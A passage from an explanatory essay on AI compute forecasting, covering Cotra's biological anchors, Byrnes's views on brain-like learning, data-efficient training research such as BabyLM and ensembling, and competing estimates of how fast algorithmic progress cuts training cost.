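Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered several starting points, or "anchors". The lowest, the lifetime anchor, is the same 10²⁴ FLOP as above.

She didn't think researchers could match it with the methods of 2020. If the anchor was the right one, she thought the most likely requirement was about a thousand times higher, or 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because the models of the time needed far more experience than a person gets. Human-made devices also usually take 1,000 to 100,000 times more resources to make than their natural counterparts, by whatever measure makes the two comparable. She then raised the estimate to 10²⁸ because companies could already have afforded some of the smaller training runs, and probably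 would have done them if those runs could produce such a valuable model.

Developers have since gone well past that level. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's adjusted figure. Grok 4 didn't cause a second Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low for methods descended from those of 2020, even with her adjustments. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who says those methods are the wrong kind of algorithm.

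At the other end of Cotra's range is the evolution anchor, which covers all the computing that nervous systems did from the first neurons to modern humans. She assumed that the typical animal over that period was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. With about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

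That is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor and 200 trillion times Grok 4's training run. A later post, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ instead, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022). Most of the remaining weight went to estimates between these two, which assume a neural network about the size of the brain that needs as much training data as the trends of the time implied.

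### How much of evolution's work developers would have to repeat

The lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that produced a baby's brain. Cotra thinks this selection optimised the brain's structure, its motivations and the rules by which its synapses change, until animals could learn quickly. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and grammar. If developers have to rediscover all this by trial and error, they will need far more computing than the lifetime figure suggests.

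Byrnes replies that the genome is too small to hold much finished knowledge. GPT-3's parameters take up about 700 gigabytes in a standard format, nearly a thousand times the size of the genome. The size difference is a good argument against the view that evolution trained the brain the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. But a solution can be short and still be hard to find. Guessing a ten-character password, for example, can take an enormous number of attempts.

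But developers can search much more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra points out that training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a high level, took about as much computing as all animal brains performed in less than a second of evolution. Animal populations were also far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival often depended on luck. These are good reasons to think 10⁴¹ FLOP is far too high. But the figure counts only what happened inside the animals. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* objects that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

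Byrnes accepts that evolution did some fine-tuning, but thinks a small team could reproduce what matters with some trial and error. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part that supplies innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a related proposal, that evolution built many highly specific "cost functions", or formulas that score how badly a learner is doing. These would train different areas of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If the brain has many cost functions and they matter for general intelligence, copying the cortex alone would not be enough.

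If a team needed 1,000 complete training runs to get the drives right, renting the computing would cost about $44 million at Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP per run, which a well-funded start-up could afford. At Carlsmith's 10²⁴, it would cost about $2.2 billion. Researchers would test most ideas on smaller systems first, so the total could be much lower, unless some abilities appear only after something like a full childhood of training.

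### Efficient hardware or an efficient algorithm

The brain's 20 watts are weaker evidence than they first appear, because low power use can come from a good algorithm or from efficient components, and neurons use very little energy for the work they do. If the savings come mostly from the components, the same algorithm on ordinary chips would need far more power. Byrnes thinks this hardly matters. A chip that used a thousand times as much energy as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

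Memory is a more serious problem. In the brain, each synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a graphics card has to fetch its data from separate memory. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second. One commenter on the 2023 post calculated that fetching a value for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses once a second would take about 100 such cards. Each neuron in the brain also connects to only a small fraction of the others, whereas graphics cards are fastest when everything connects to everything. The commenter estimated that a card would spend so many operations on missing connections that matching the brain's 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would require about 10¹⁷.

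Byrnes answers that a computer wouldn't need to store every synapse, because the brain's synapses hold much less information than their number suggests. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, all of which the card could read 100 times a second. He raised that limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change doesn't affect his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes is about four times what fits in the card's own memory. The commenter also thinks that compressed information generally takes more computing to use.

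Byrnes sees little reason to expect that a compact version of the brain's sparse, bulky network would need more operations. He estimates that the parts of the cortex that do roughly what GPT-3 does perform about 3 × 10¹² operations per thought, while GPT-3 needs only a tenth of that for one pass forwards and backwards through its network. By this very rough comparison, the brain's network doesn't save any operations. The comparison also suggests that brains don't think more efficiently than language models, so any algorithmic advantage they have would be in how they learn.

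### Whether the cortex already works like a transformer

The commenter doubts Byrnes's assumption that the brain uses a much better algorithm than today's models do. Several studies have found that activity inside language models predicts activity in the language areas of the human brain, and the commenter takes this to mean that models and brains perform mostly the same computations on very different hardware. People learn language from far fewer words than models do, but a larger network can generally learn more from the same data. On this view, the brain is like a very large model trained on very little text.

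The commenter estimates that training the brain's language areas takes 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, which is 30 to 300 times less than the 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, but calls the two totals "fairly close". If this is right, the brain is evidence that developers could train larger models on less data, and perhaps save some computing as well, but not that there is an undiscovered kind of learning.

Byrnes thinks the brain studies show less than this. He imagines that the visual cortex is a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, but that scientists have invented only simpler networks that treat each part separately. The simpler networks would learn many of the same features, such as edges, and their activity would match the brain's quite well. Scientists might then conclude that they had found the brain's algorithm, even though they had missed the idea that makes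 it efficient.

His example shows that similar activity can't establish that two systems learn in the same way, though it doesn't show that they learn differently either. The best evidence of a difference is still what people can do after little experience, but part of that ability could come from innate drives or from brain regions outside the cortex. In that case, developers might be able to add the missing parts to a language model, as Hassabis expects, and the resulting model might be no cheaper to train.

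### When someone might find the algorithm

The brain may be evidence that general AI could need less computing, but it doesn't indicate when anyone will build it, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible without indicating when the first aeroplane would fly. Byrnes accepts this limitation. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and added that nobody really knows.

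One objection is that companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes agrees that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

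Even if someone finds the algorithm, the first version will probably be inefficient. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that comes to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training used. Only the largest companies could afford that, so they would have the new AI first. The reply predicts that a system able to automate large parts of AI research will appear on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

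Byrnes considered this in 2023 and thought the first version could just as well come from a university group or a start-up, because people run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones. Yet when he listed the ways his estimate might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he put first a similar possibility, that researchers might miss one of the principles that make the brain efficient, build general AI anyway by using vastly more computing, and still not know the principle years later.

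## Learning from less data, and what it costs in computing

A language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets, limits entrants to 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes that amount as typical of human language acquisition. Llama 3 8B got more than 100,000 times as much text.

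This gap is good evidence that a better way of learning exists, but such a method wouldn't necessarily take less computing.

### Why published ratios differ

Flapping Airplanes, a start-up working on this problem, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. But startups.gallery's profile, *Flapping Airplanes*, gives a human total of "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood", which would mean Llama was trained on only about 5,000 times as much text. The ratio depends heavily on how many words a person is assumed to take in and which model is used for comparison. The table uses 1.3 tokens per word, the rate in Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser's *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

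| Text credited to a person | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Llama 3 8B (15 trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million words (BabyLM's lower limit) | 23,000 times as much | 1.2 million times as much |
| 100 million words (BabyLM's upper limit) | 2,300 times as much | 115,000 times as much |
| 3 billion tokens ("a few billion") | 100 times as much | 5,000 times as much |

None of these figures strictly measures data efficiency, because the person and the model end up with different abilities. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can answer some questions about law and chemistry in several languages, which no child can do, but it lacks many abilities that a child has.

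Word counts also leave out most of what a child learns from. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and they can drop a cup to find out what happens. They also start with whatever evolution built into the brain. The organisers of *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS hope that linking language to other senses will help models learn from less data. Adding captioned photographs, which capture little of a child's experience, hasn't helped much so far. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry beat the image-and-text models built by the challenge's own organisers. The only entry in the image-and-text track in 2025 scored below the organisers' models on both language and vision, though Charpentier and colleagues think the track's design may be partly to blame.

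### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to save data is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text, and that the benefit then fades quickly. With too many passes or too many parameters, a model starts to overfit. It might memorise that one sentence about a plumber ends in "Tuesday", which lowers its error on the training text but doesn't help it predict new text.

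Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They expect this to become a practical question, because the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the amount of web text by only 3%. They trained models on 200 million tokens and measured the error on text the models hadn't seen. With standard methods, their lowest error was 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

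Their first remedy was stronger regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting the quirks of its training text. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each training step:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient + λθ)

θ is a parameter, the gradient is the direction that increases the error, η sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the decay. A parameter that helps with thousands of sentences is repeatedly pushed back up, while one that helps only with the plumber is pushed up once per pass and shrinks the rest of the time. Developers usually set λ to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models here was about 30 times higher. With that change, bigger models again did better than smaller ones, and the fitted curve levelled off at an error of 3.43.

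The second remedy was ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of documents, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the same answer. A film review might reveal the critic's opinion in its first line and again in its last. A model that has learned to use the first line gains little from learning to use the last, but a second model may happen to learn the last line first, and the average uses both.

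Combining the two remedies gave an estimated limit of 3.17, which standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble takes a lot of computing to run, because every member has to process every token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* partly solves this with distillation. Eight models with 300 million parameters each generated text, and a single new model of that size trained on a mixture of this text and the original. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size. It takes less computing to run than the ensemble, but producing it still requires training the eight teachers first.

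### The computing bill

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, counting repeated tokens every time, the cost of a data-efficient method relative to an ordinary one is roughly

relative compute = (model size × passes × number of models × work per parameter) ÷ data saving,

where each term is a multiple of the ordinary run's. For the five-model ensemble, the models were 2.3 times as large as the 600-million-parameter one and, by the rule Kim and colleagues used for ensembles, made 16 passes instead of four. Multiplying by five models gives about 47, and dividing by the data saving of 3.75 leaves about 12. On these assumptions, the ensemble needed a quarter of the text and 12 times the computing.

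Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) takes the same trade much further. It is an open contest to reach the lowest error from 100 million tokens, with almost no limit on computing in one track. On 19 March 2026 Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in all, had matched the error a standard model would reach with a billion tokens.

The contest's record for that day took about 44 hours on 16 H100s, or 704 H100-hours. By Q Labs' figures, one ordinary pass over 100 million tokens takes about 0.08 H100-hours. A pass over a billion would take 0.8 if the model stayed the same size, or 8 if it grew in proportion to the data. So using a tenth of the text took roughly 90 to 900 times as much computing. At $2 per H100-hour, the record run cost about $1,400, while the pass over a billion tokens would cost $1.60 to $16.

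Part of the extra computing came from looping layers. Halfway through training, Q Labs began running ten of the model's 30 layers four extra times, which more than doubled the computing per token without adding parameters. Gülbahar and colleagues also trained looped models, on 10 million to 100 million words. Their best looped model beat a standard model three times its size but used substantially more computing. They write that their "goal is not to improve compute efficiency".

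Some of the Slowrun's progress didn't need extra computing, though. In early March, an ensemble took nearly seven hours on eight H100s to reach an error of 3.218. By 26 April, a single model reached 3.195 in 59 minutes on the same hardware, thanks to many small changes, such as averaging the parameters from different points in training. Q Labs counts an hour on that hardware as about 100 times the computing of one ordinary pass, so learning from 100 million tokens this way still takes a lot of computing. But the amount needed to reach an error of about 3.2 fell about sevenfold in under two months.

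### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues tested training sets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same data saving at any scale. Llama 3 8B's training set was nearly 10,000 times larger than their largest, so the prediction is a large extrapolation at that scale.

A later study gives some reason for doubt. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the Chinchilla formula to include recycled text:

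error = floor + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of fresh text, and D′ is the amount of text that repeats or paraphrases it. The new term, η, is the value of a recycled token compared with a fresh one, from 0 to 1. They found that η keeps falling as a developer adds recycled text, so the total benefit has a limit, which is lower for larger models. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition helps a 30-million-parameter model at most as much as adding about 14 times the original amount of fresh text. The limit is about four times the original amount for a 600-million-parameter model, the largest they trained, and about one and a half times when extrapolated to 7 billion parameters.

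Qin and colleagues tested repetition and paraphrasing with single models, so ensembles may do better. But if these limits apply to frontier models, a developer who runs out of text can't make up for the shortage just by buying more chips.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

BabyLM is a better test than the Slowrun of whether a clever method can replace more computing, because since 2025 it has limited models to about ten passes over their training text. The organisers added this limit after extra passes improved results in 2024, which gave teams with more computing an advantage. With the limit in place, they found no strong relationship between training compute and scores in the text-only tracks.

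The method did matter. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Trained on 100 million words, its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, against 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 model of about the same size that also made ten passes over the data. GPT-BERT therefore learned more from the same amount of data, with roughly the same amount of computing. None of the 2025 entries in that track beat it, and the best scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the 2025 winner scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT. It kept changing which words it blanked out, to concentrate on those it predicted least accurately.

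The 2026 entries are also modest advances. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a model that beat the plain GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests, but GPT-2 is the weaker of the usual baselines. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-parameter model that reuses its layers. It scored 35.4 overall, slightly below the 37.4 of a GPT-2 model ten times its size.

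Models can learn grammar from small amounts of text. Some of the 2025 models were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) had already concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust rules of language from about as much language as a person learns from, though not yet in the way people do. The models did much worse on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

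They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt, an ability that accounts for much of large models' usefulness. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the internal mechanisms for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child learns to do it with far fewer, so BabyLM has closed the gap for grammar but not for most other abilities.

### When less data would also mean less computing

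A data-efficient method saves computing when it cuts data by a larger factor than its increases in passes over the data, number of models, model size and work per token, multiplied together. Suppose a new learning rule needed a hundredth of the text, with one pass, one model of the usual size and the usual work per token. Training would then take a hundredth of the computing. A run on the scale of Grok 4's would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, and would cost about $11 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume. If the same rule needed a model 100 times larger, it would save no computing.

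We can't tell from the brain which of these is more likely. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than training Llama 3 8B took, although a person encounters far less text. People get far more out of that computing than Llama does, but this may be partly because they use an enormous amount of it on each word.

Saving data is easier when a model has already been trained on a lot of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers further trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of four averaged 40.4% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the usual settings. If each of the four made at most four passes over the data, together they processed at most 64 billion tokens, so they may have saved some computing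 as well. Much of the gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which might also have improved the 73-billion-token run.

Data efficiency would save computing most directly where developers have to use computing to generate the data. In reinforcement learning, every solution the model tries requires inference. A model that learned as much from one attempt as today's models do from a hundred would need far fewer attempts.

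### Laboratories that want a different learning method

Flapping Airplanes is the best-known company trying to train models on much less data. Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded it in San Francisco in late 2025. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has no product yet. The founders are open to replacing gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train all of today's language models. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes their approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it.

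Outsiders can't yet judge how well this is going, because the company keeps its specific research directions secret, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*. In October its founders described more conventional work, which would make AI cheaper without changing how it learns. They have been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting even 10% more from each chip would be very valuable.

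Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Thomas Reardon runs Flourish, which wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Stanciuc notes that Flourish was reportedly raising about $500 million in May. Q Labs has published its results and code, but its data saving is tenfold, compared with Tworek's target of 100-fold and a human advantage that Flapping Airplanes estimates to be at least 100,000-fold.

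Not everyone making these bets expects cheaper models. In January Smith said he suspected that data-efficient models might not reduce inference costs and could be larger than today's, citing the human brain as a precedent, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). The company's early commercial case was that a business with only a small collection of its own records could train a model on them, which today's methods do badly however many chips the business rents.

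## How much algorithmic advances have cut the cost of training

The start-ups trying to replace today's learning methods hope to make training at least a hundred times cheaper. Ordinary research has already made it much cheaper. A model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and $73 in early 2026. Both figures come from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose free program nanochat trains the $73 model.

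Byrnes tries to explain this 600-fold drop in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that cheaper chips contributed a factor of 6, better data a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and software better fitted to the hardware a factor of 2.5. If he is roughly right, seven years of research made the learning algorithm itself only five times more efficient, whereas most published estimates put progress at several-fold every year.

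The size and sources of these savings affect how plausible another big breakthrough is. If a few ideas produced most of the savings, one more idea might produce another large one. Past progress is weaker evidence for a single missing idea if the savings came from better data or hundreds of small refinements.

### Two ways of measuring the rate

One method measures progress at a fixed level of ability, such as a score on a test. Researchers find the models that reached that level, pick out each one that used less training compute than any before it, and plot the compute those models used against their release dates. The slope of a line through the points is the rate of progress. If the lowest training compute falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a year, progress at that level is tenfold a year.

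These lines often pass through only a few points, so one odd pair of models can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, a line through those two models implies progress of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed to train an image classifier halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%.

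The alternative is to fit one formula to many models at once, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 models, using their error at predicting standard collections of text. They extended the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more useful as the years pass:

error = floor + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

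N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The growth rates g and h measure how quickly researchers got better at using parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed hardware budget, "effective compute" grows at the rate g + h. Effective compute is the amount of compute older methods would need to match what newer methods achieve on that budget.

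In Ho and colleagues' best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls almost threefold each year and about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Later writers often date the 22,000-fold figure from 2012, when the dataset begins.

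Developers also used about a million times more compute over the same nine years, and this contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did. In a separate calculation in the same study, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its summary figure, a gain of two- to sixfold a year.

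### Faster estimates for recent models

The 2024 study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on an index of AI ability, he fitted a line to the decline in training compute needed to reach that score, then combined the slopes. An average using weights he chose gave a 60-fold reduction a year, while the median slope gave 16-fold. He expected a reduction of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

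Scher's numbers measure how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Developers who are catching up know the ability is achievable and can often use distillation, so they can progress quickly even when the leaders' own methods improve slowly. This catch-up rate is the more relevant one for judging how soon others could reproduce a dangerous model, but it is a poor guide to how soon anyone will build general AI.

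Benchmarks also go out of date, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, from near zero when the benchmark is far too hard for the model, through 50% when ability and difficulty match, to near 100% when the benchmark is far too easy. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both. The paper's main method gave an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year. Fitting lines through the cheapest models gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a middle value of about 10-fold.

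After reviewing all this in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thinks most of the individual estimates are poor, but that it would be a strange coincidence if different methods all wrongly showed rapid progress. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That suggests an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

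Ho also sees a problem with his own guess. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a broadly similar design. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek's methods would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, and he doubts that the differences between the two designs could account for that.

### Reasons to suspect a lower rate

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can distort the result, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

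Suppose one laboratory has excellent methods and trains a leading model on a modest amount of text, while a rival with worse methods uses ten times as much text to produce an equally good model. Someone comparing only the amounts of text and the results might conclude that extra text hardly helps. A statistical fit to such data will then understate how much of the improvement in models over the years came from more data and overstate how much came from better methods.

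There is some evidence that the 2024 study overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. In the Chinchilla formula, β measures how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. Its value is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but the study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the growth rate nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year.

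Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods tend to have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for his 2024 estimate.

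Byrnes gets a low figure by a different method, adding up the known improvements. He regards the transformer and finding the right balance between model size and data as major advances. By his estimate, all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, account for a factor of two or three. He gives several other well-known changes a combined factor of less than 1.5, and allows another factor of two for newer tricks.

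This total leaves out better data, methods that let models handle long documents, and reasoning training, which Byrnes considers important but hard to express as a saving in compute. It also leaves out the engineering that keeps chips busy. He thinks this engineering can save a lot of money but can't keep improving exponentially, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were together producing about a fourfold improvement a year. Byrnes objects that seven years at that rate would produce a 16,000-fold improvement, and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of their capacity it uses fall from 60% to 40%, and then bring the share back to 60%. Counting both the extra chips and the recovery as progress would count part of the same gain twice.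 A commenter replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, which could be faster than in earlier years.

Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model. In his first version, he estimated that improvements other than the transformer and the balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of only three to five. He raised this to ten after commenters pointed to many newer techniques. One commenter estimated that Muon, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), gave about a twofold improvement. His total could rise again as researchers measure more of these techniques.

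### How much of the gain is better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include every improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, including those from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the total. Early developers trained models on fairly raw web pages. Developers now filter out poor text, choose the mixture of subjects carefully, and have AI systems write new examples of the tasks they want a model to perform.

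Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this idea in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. The 2019 text came from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a much larger collection, filtered by a program that had learned to predict which pages improve a model.

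The largest of these models took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or about $22 of computing at the prices Denain and Wu assume. At that scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores on ten fairly easy tests as much as 12 times more compute would have. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped only as much as 3.7 times more compute.

The two factors multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The benefits of better data and better recipes therefore overlap, and multiplying the separate estimates would overstate progress about threefold.

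The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so poor text harms it more. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the remaining text many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites research in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was better not to filter. Patel and Han also note that many changes to models were valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing, and a $22 experiment can't measure that.

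Better data also explains some estimates more easily than others. The 2024 study measured how well models predict a few fixed collections of text. Byrnes thinks cleaner or more educational training data improves those predictions only slightly, though the study couldn't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data. Scher used test scores, which developers can raise by collecting or generating suitable training examples, so better data may account for much more of his 16- to 60-fold estimate.

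| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining, main method | 6-fold |
| MIRI (Scher) | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
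| Byrnes | Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3-fold |

The low figures at the bottom of the table don't refute the high ones above them, because they count fewer kinds of improvement. But they suggest that the steady discovery of better learning algorithms is a small part of what people usually call algorithmic progress. If data is the larger part, general AI might keep getting cheaper to train without any conceptual breakthrough.

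### What the 22,000-fold gain is made of

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2024 estimate by testing individual ideas. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made little difference. Moving the normalisation step reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of marking each word's position by 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output, by 1.17.

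Multiplying the separate gains together gives a prediction that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by analogy with a car. Putting a Model T engine into a modern car might make the car run far worse than a Model T, because the other parts don't suit that engine. Someone who tested every part this way would overestimate how much each had improved.

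The researchers added estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, but the total gain at small scale was still only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. The rest had to come from something they hadn't tested, or from improvements that help more in larger training runs.

They therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Replacing the transformer's newer components with older ones hardly changed how quickly its error fell with compute, so its growing advantage seems to come from the basic design. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute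 needed by a factor of 352.

The other improvement whose benefit grows with scale is the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens of text, while the newer rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. At that scale, the newer rule can match the older rule's error with 3.7 times less compute. The saving is greater in bigger runs because the older rule increases model size faster than data. Some developers may never have followed the older rule, and they would have gained less from the correction.

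The remaining improvements, including mixture-of-experts, add a factor of 2.6. The whole reconstruction is then

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

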